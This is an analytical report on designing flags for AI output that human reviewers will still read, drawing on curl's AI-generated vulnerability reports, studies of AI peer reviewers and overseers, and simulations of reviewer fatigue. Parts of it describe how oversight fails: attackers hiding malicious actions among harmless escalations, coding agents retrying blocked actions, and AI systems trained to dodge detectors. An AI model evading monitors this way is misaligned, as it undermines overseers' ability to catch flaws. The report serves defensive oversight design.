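|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 2 a week | About 15–16% |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| Start of 2026, before rewards ended | 20 | None |
| April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| November 2026, one automated scan | 45 at once | 11% |

Better reports did not reduce the maintainers' workload. In the first half of 2025, two reports a week at 5% meant one real vulnerability about every ten weeks. By late May 2026, Stenberg was receiving more than one report a day. If 15% were still genuine, that was about one real vulnerability a week, along with six other reports. The share of genuine reports had tripled, but so had the number of reports that were not vulnerabilities. Each real one also took far more work than a false one, because the maintainers had to verify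 it, write a fix, find out when the flaw had appeared and publish an advisory. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, wrote that 18 reports arrived on one day in May, as many as in two months two years earlier.

He described working more than his usual 50 hours a week, and his wife worried about his hours for the first time. He was overloaded but did not much distrust the reports, most of which he thought were accurate.

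The reports now often include a working demonstration of the flaw, which saves the maintainers a lot of time. But they have also become harder to check because they run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves. Stenberg would prefer a short opening paragraph written by a person.

AI systems remain poor at judging how serious their findings are. In May 2026 curl received a report made with Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding security flaws, that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers agreed with one. Three of the others described behavior that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities, sent 45 more. Stenberg and his colleagues classified them as follows:

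- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 were not bugs at all.
- 1 was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

The maintainers counted 11% of these reports as vulnerabilities and another 80% as ordinary bugs, so 91% identified something to fix. They had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so the 11% would probably have been higher under the old one. Ordinary bugs had made up about 43% of reports from earlier in the year.

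In October, curl fixed one of its worst flaws in years, which an Anthropic researcher had found with the same scanner. In rare conditions, the flaw could have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. Because only a small share of the November findings were serious, a maintainer who judged the scanner by that batch alone could easily have given its next report too little attention.

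The curl maintainers seem to have kept reading carefully where the paid testers did not, though nobody has tested them with planted reports. They have stronger reasons to read carefully, because they feel personally responsible for software that billions of devices depend on, and some earn their living from supporting it. A wrong dismissal is also more likely to have consequences for them than a wrong click in a coding session. Stenberg notes that if the project refuses to register a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and someone else will register it.

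The maintainers limited the number of reports they received rather than read them less carefully. They accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg wrote that they felt relief within days, returned to neglected work, and had no emergencies. He could not yet tell whether attackers had benefited. From October 26, they asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly so that outsiders could help assess them. This gives attackers more time to study unfixed flaws, a risk the project accepted only for the less serious ones. It also relies on reporters to judge severity first, which Stenberg considers safe because they almost never understate a problem.

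## Designing flags for AI output that people will still read

The curl maintainers had little control over what strangers' AI systems sent them, but an organization that checks its own AI systems' output can decide how many flags its reviewers get, what each flag contains, and what happens to unreviewed work.

### 543 flags or 93

Suppose an organization uses AI to produce 10,000 data analyses a week, and 50 of them are seriously flawed. A detector flags 90% of the flawed analyses and 5% of the sound ones. That makes 45 true flags and about 498 false ones, so only about 8% of the flags are true. At 15 minutes each, reviewing all 543 would take about 136 hours a week, more than three full-time jobs.

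Suppose a second filter checks the flags before anyone sees them, and passes on 95% of the true ones and 10% of the false. That leaves about 93 flags, 46% of them true, which take 23 hours to review. The filter drops about two true flags a week, so reviewers catch more flaws only if they recognize a larger share of the true flags when the list is shorter. The table assumes that hurried reviewers recognize 30% of the true flags and unhurried ones 90%.

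| | Detector alone | With a second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a week | 543 | 93 |
| True flags | 45 | 43 |
| Precision | 8% | 46% |
| Review time at 15 minutes each | 136 hours | 23 hours |
| True flags that reviewers recognize | 30% | 90% |
| Flaws caught | about 13 | about 38 |

The recognition rates are invented, and the result depends on them. If reviewers recognized 90% of the true flags on both lists, the filter would save 112 hours but miss two more flaws a week. The long list would catch more flaws only if reviewers recognized more than about 86% of its true flags.

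For a single reviewer with 40 hours, 30% is realistic even without fatigue. That reviewer has time for 160 flags, and would catch about 12 flaws by checking a random 160 properly. Four full-time reviewers would have time for the whole list, so they would do worse on it than on the short one only if its low precision made them less careful. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment caught 70% of cancers when about 1% of the images showed one and 88% when half did. At those rates, reviewers would catch about 32 flaws from the long list and 38 from the short one, a much smaller gain than in the table.

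### How many flaws real detectors catch

AI reviewers in recent tests on scientific papers caught fewer flaws than the invented detector does. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, then ran twelve AI reviewers on them. The highest catch rate was 71% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. Catch rates for three leading models given the same prompt differed by about 50 percentage points, and the choice of model mattered more than anything else the researchers varied.

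For most of the systems, fewer than 10% of the problems they reported in the original papers were false. That is far better than the 54% in the example, but the two figures count different things. A reviewer that points out a real typo has raised a correct flag, but the typo doesn't make the paper seriously flawed. Likewise, most of the scanner reports that curl received in November were correct but described only ordinary bugs. An organization should therefore measure precision against the kind of flaw it wants people to spend time on.

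In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 of them but wrote 512 comments. Spending 15 minutes on each comment would take a person 128 hours, or almost 13 hours per paper. Nobody checked how many of the other comments were correct, so the precision is unknown.

Pooling the output of all eleven systems on the leaderboard raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93. Together they wrote 3,641 comments, and although many must be duplicates, a reviewer would still have a very long list to work through. GPT-5.5 cost about four cents to run for each error it caught, so nearly all the cost of a flag is the reviewer's time.

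### What a flag should contain

Under the rule for when an alert is worth checking, cutting the time per check helps as much as raising precision. If reviewers needed three minutes per flag, they could check all 543 flags in 27 hours. A flag should therefore include the evidence a reviewer would otherwise have to look up. For example, a reviewer can confirm "The abstract reports 412 patients, but the groups in the results add up to 398" in a minute, but would have to search through the paper to check "The sample sizes may be inconsistent."

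Software can often collect this evidence itself. Zubeldia and colleagues also built one of the systems they tested, Skepthical, which checks equations with computer algebra, checks numbers by running code, and looks up the papers that an author cites. In astrophysics it caught 47% of the citation errors, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, apparently because the other models already knew that literature better and had less need to look papers up.

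AI agents also often attach an account of the steps they took. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how these accounts affect AI overseers, models that approve or reject another model's work. Five overseers judged restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks, each with a list of the customer's requirements. A recommendation either met every requirement or broke exactly one, and the overseers could always see the customer reviews that revealed the problem. The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence the same and varied the account, from none to a detailed walk-through in which the agent claimed to have verified everything.

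Across 4,551 judgments, the overseers caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average, whatever the account. But they also rejected 60% of the good recommendations when given detailed accounts, compared with 39% when given none. The detail made them more suspicious but no better at telling good work from bad. Most of the effect came from three open models, one of which rejected 58% of good recommendations without an account and 96% with the most elaborate account. Two Anthropic models changed much less.

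Those figures come from runs in which the customer reviews did not show which restaurant they described. In about 60% of the false alarms, the overseer reported that it could not connect the evidence to a restaurant. Adding the restaurant's name eliminated those reports and cut the three open models' false alarms by 21 to 32 percentage points when the account was most elaborate. False alarms still rose with the amount of detail.

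If such an overseer served as the second filter in the example, with the same error rates, reviewers would get about 239 flags at 19% precision without the accounts and 344 at 13% with detailed ones. Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed accounts would be worth using only if a miss were about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm, but half of the recommendations in their study were flawed. When 50 results in 10,000 are flawed, a miss would have to be about 3,000 times as harmful.

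Nobody gave these tasks to people, who may react differently. A confident account could just as easily reassure a human reviewer who has 90 more flags to read. Either way, it is safer to show reviewers the evidence and leave out the AI's claims about how carefully it worked. The automated check in Claude Code likewise doesn't receive the agent's explanations. Chen and colleagues' result covers only obvious errors, and a detailed account might help an overseer find a flaw hidden in the steps.

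### Why escalating everything can be less safe

Flagging nearly everything could backfire, even for an organization that fears a missed flaw far more than a false alarm. Turan (2026) showed how with a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. The simulation covered 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package, and included many deliberately hard cases. Turan labeled 42 actions safe and 83 dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A language model scored the risk of each action, and the software either let it run or escalated it to a reviewer.

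Turan first treated the reviewer as perfect and a missed action of the worst kind as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Under these assumptions, the best policy was to escalate almost everything. Turan then simulated a reviewer who tires, judging perfectly up to a certain number of actions and becoming two percentage points less reliable with each further action, down to a minimum of 20%.

| Actions before the reviewer tires | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
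|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulation assumes its fatigue curve, as Turan says, and nobody has fitted that curve to real people, so the results show only what would follow if reviewers tired in this way. If reviewers never tired, escalating everything would always be the safest policy. The best shares to escalate also don't transfer to other work, because two thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, compared with one result in 200 in the example.

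The same curve gives another estimate for the example. Suppose one reviewer handled 109 flags a day from the long list or 19 from the short one, started fresh each morning, and tired after 25 flags. The reviewer would recognize about 53% of the true flags on the long list, or 24 flaws, and all of them on the short list, or 43 flaws. The short list also did better in the earlier table, but this estimate isn't independent evidence, since both calculations assume that attention declines.

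Attackers could also exploit a tired reviewer. In the simulation, one malicious action was hidden among harmless ones. If the software escalated 88% of the harmless actions, the attack had a 40% chance of success after 50 of them. If it escalated 26%, the attack always failed until there were about 100 harmless actions, then its chance of success rose to about 80%, the highest the model allows, by about 250.

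Turan's model also assumes that a tired reviewer approves most of what arrives. If the software held every action until someone had properly reviewed it, extra escalations would delay work but would not let dangerous actions through. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend something similar in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. They suggest setting a maximum load per reviewer and, if the queue exceeds it, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. Delays can also do harm, as the hospital trial of hard stops showed, so this approach works best where waiting does little harm.

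### Random checks of unflagged work

People who review only flagged results never see the flaws the detector missed. In the example, 9,907 results a week go unreviewed after the second filter, and about seven of them are seriously flawed. The usual way to look for these is to check a random sample of the 9,907.

When software sorts the documents in a lawsuit, lawyers use an "elusion test" to estimate how many relevant ones it missed. The test takes a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to review or hand over and measures the share that are relevant, according to ACEDS, an association for specialists in electronic evidence. According to Hunton, a law firm, a US court promoted the test's benefits even though the parties had agreed on a simple keyword search.

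As with the retired drug warnings, finding no flaws in a sample of 300 unflagged results would show only that probably fewer than about 1% of them are flawed. That would still allow for about 99 flaws among all 9,907, when there are really only seven. If there were 99, the flags would be catching only about 30% of all flaws. Checking the sample would also take 75 hours, more than three times as long as reviewing the flags.

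Even if the detector missed all 50 flaws, a random sample of 300 results would contain none of them about 22% of the time, so a sample without flaws can't rule out a useless detector. ACEDS warns that sampling becomes increasingly burdensome when relevant documents are very rare. Ten weeks of samples would cover 3,000 results and should include about two flaws. Finding two would put the weekly number of unflagged flaws between 1 and 24, provided that nobody had updated the AI system or the detector during that time.

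An organization can find more flaws by sampling some groups more heavily. The second filter drops about 450 flags a week, and one in 200 of those results is flawed, compared with one in about 1,900 of the results that the detector never flagged. Checking a dropped flag is therefore almost ten times as likely to find a flaw. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), which describes a tool for overseeing AI-written research, similarly suggests focusing review on papers with borderline scores instead of spreading it equally across the collection.

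The organization still needs to check some results that the detector rated perfectly safe, because they may contain a kind of flaw the detector can't recognize. Finding two flaws among 450 dropped flags doesn't show how many flaws are in the other 9,457 results. To estimate total misses, the organization also has to weight each group by its size.

### Planting flaws on purpose

Planted flaws give much more information per hour because the organization knows where they are. Airports do this with a system called threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of real bags. The system records whether the security officer noticed and gives immediate feedback. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that officers at one European airport caught 88% of the projected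 threats. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who catch too few have to retrain and pass a test before screening again.

SOCs can plant attacks in a similar way. In *SAIBERSOC*, Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020) built a tool that assembles an attack from recorded network traffic, changes the addresses to fit the organization's network, and inserts it among ordinary traffic. It then compares analysts' reports with the known addresses of the attacker and victim.

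To test the method, they had 124 students work in 63 groups on copies of a university's SOC. Every group faced the same two attacks. Half the groups used the standard detection rules. For the other half, the researchers switched off 14% of the active rules, which flagged things like chat programs and had nothing to do with either attack. Of the groups with the standard rules, 57% reported at least one attack, compared with 71% of the groups with the irrelevant rules off.

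That difference could be due to chance. The stronger result is that the odds of reporting an attack that raised only one high-priority alert were about three times as high for the groups with fewer irrelevant rules. There was no clear difference for the other attack, which raised many alerts. This is direct experimental evidence that removing irrelevant alerts helps people notice the relevant ones, and it helped most with the alert that was easiest to overlook. But the participants were students who had 50 minutes and knew that at least one attack was coming.

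In the example, the organization could plant 20 flaws a week among the 10,000 results before the detector sees them. About 17 would reach the reviewers as flags and take them about four hours. If the detector, the filter and the reviewers work as assumed, people would catch about 77 of the 100 flaws planted over five weeks, which puts the true catch rate between about 68% and 85%. Since they also catch about 38 real flaws a week, the organization could estimate that about 50 occur each week and that 11 or 12 get through. It would learn more from the 20 hours spent on planted flaws than from 75 hours of random checks.

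The estimate is reliable only if the planted flaws resemble real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 projected images, and 34% appeared to contain an artifact or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray but 8% for those projected onto bags. In a sample of 50 contradictions that a language model wrote into papers for the benchmark *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters found that 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences. If people caught 90% of the planted flaws because those were easier to spot than real ones, the organization would conclude that only about four real flaws get through each week, a third of the true number.

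Harder test cases can come from real flaws that someone found earlier, or from deleting text. Litvak's first set of planted errors was so easy that the models found nearly all of them, and removing text made the later set harder. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers reported every measure they took. A reviewer who checks only what is on the page will not notice that this statement is missing.

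Planted flaws also change the work they measure. In the example, they would raise precision from 46% to about 55% and give reviewers regular feedback, which might keep them searching carefully. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects in each image when threats are rare. But the measured rate then applies to reviewers who expect some flags to be tests, and who may do worse if the tests stop. The organization must also remove every planted flaw before anyone uses the result.

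Reid and colleagues suggest another test that uses real cases. Reviewers would judge some past cases with plenty of time, and the organization would compare those judgments with what reviewers catch under their normal load. The difference would show how many flaws reviewers miss because of their workload, but not which flaws they miss even when they have time.

### Where the comparison with hospitals and SOCs breaks down

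As with drug warnings and intrusion alarms, serious problems in AI output are rare, and reviewers seldom learn whether they were right to dismiss a flag. But AI output differs in several ways, some of which make alert fatigue easier to avoid.

An AI system can investigate its own flags, for example by rerunning a calculation or opening a cited paper, whereas most drug-interaction software only checks whether two names appear in a table. SOC agents can investigate too, but often the evidence they need was never recorded. The results in the example are mostly documents and code, so much of the evidence is available. Asking a model to think again without giving it new evidence is less promising, since the SOC agents that reviewed their own verdicts changed more of them from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

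AI work can also be redone easily. A hospital can't take back a drug that a patient has swallowed, but the organization could discard all 543 flagged results and have the AI produce them again without involving a reviewer. At the usual rate of one flaw in 200, about three of the new results would be flawed. Together with the five flaws that the detector missed, that makes about eight a week, compared with the 11 or 12 that get through the filter and the reviewers.

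This calculation is optimistic because flaws tend to come from hard or ambiguous tasks. If the AI got 30 of the 45 flawed tasks wrong again, redoing the work would leave about 37 flaws. Running the detector on the new results would catch most of these, but each attempt is another chance for a flaw to get past it, as when a coding agent retries blocked actions. A task whose results the detector flags two or three times should therefore go to a person. Redoing work also doesn't help if the AI has already sent an email or deleted a file.

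The most serious weakness of using one AI to check another is that both may make the same mistakes. A doctor reading a drug warning knows things that aren't in the database, but two language models may have learned the same misconception from similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar errors.

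Using a checker from a different company might reduce the overlap in errors, but the evidence conflicts. *Correlated Errors* found that models from the same developer share more errors, while *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another type of automated judge made errors in the same places, so running one after the other helped little. Litvak's result is more encouraging. Pooling general-purpose models raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 91, which would be impossible if they all missed the same errors.

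If 20 of the 50 flaws in the example came from misconceptions that the detector shares, and it missed those but caught 90% of the rest, it would flag 27 flaws instead of 45. Testing with planted flaws might not reveal this weakness, particularly if the same model wrote them. Checks that don't depend on a model's beliefs, such as running the code, are the best protection, followed by review by people who know the subject.

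AI systems can also adapt to the detector, as attackers do. A system trained to avoid flags may learn to produce flaws that the detector doesn't recognize, so Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the monitors' scores out of training.

The last difference is that the volume of AI output can grow quickly. The number of prescriptions in a hospital depends on how many patients it has, but the organization in the example could double its output overnight, which would raise the number of flags from 93 to 186. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), an economic model of scientific publishing, describes the same problem: AI makes papers easier to write, but readers have no more attention to check them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that human review exists in name only once the volume of material persistently exceeds reviewers' capacity, and that Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight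 of high-risk systems, assumes that reviewers can keep up.

### Broad review or a few well-supported flags

The main argument for having people review broadly is that a flag can only point to the kinds of flaw the detector looks for. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 human and AI criticisms of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0% of their criticisms and pairs of human reviewers in 3.1%, so a second person adds more new criticisms than a second AI. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) likewise found that people and pooled AI reviewers mostly flagged different paragraphs. Neither result shows that the human criticisms were more important.

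People may also need to stay in charge of checking. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a randomized study in which 103 teams assessed whether research could be reproduced. Teams without AI scored 94%, AI-assisted teams 91%, and AI-led teams about 37%. The teams without AI also found more coding errors. Reid and colleagues recommend reserving a share of decisions for people to help reviewers keep their skills.

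The main argument for a few well-supported flags is that they save time. Reading all 10,000 results would take 2,500 hours a week, the work of more than 60 full-time reviewers. If they caught 70% of the flaws, as the radiologists did when cancer was rare, they would find 35. Reviewing the short list would find about 38 in 23 hours. Reviewers would probably catch less than 70% if they had to read faster. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, most people approved a clearly dangerous command.

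Broad review makes more sense when volumes are small and stakes are high. An organization with 50 results a week could read them all in under 13 hours, and should if a single flaw could kill someone. Broad review also makes sense when a detector is new, because nobody yet knows what it misses.

In the example, one full-time reviewer could do some of both. The 93 flags would take 23 hours and the planted ones four, leaving time to read about 50 unflagged results closely. If chosen at random, these would include a serious flaw only about once every six months, so reading them would catch few flaws and be even less useful for estimating how many there are. It could still be worth the time if it revealed a kind of problem the detector wasn't designed to find, such as a missing disclosure.
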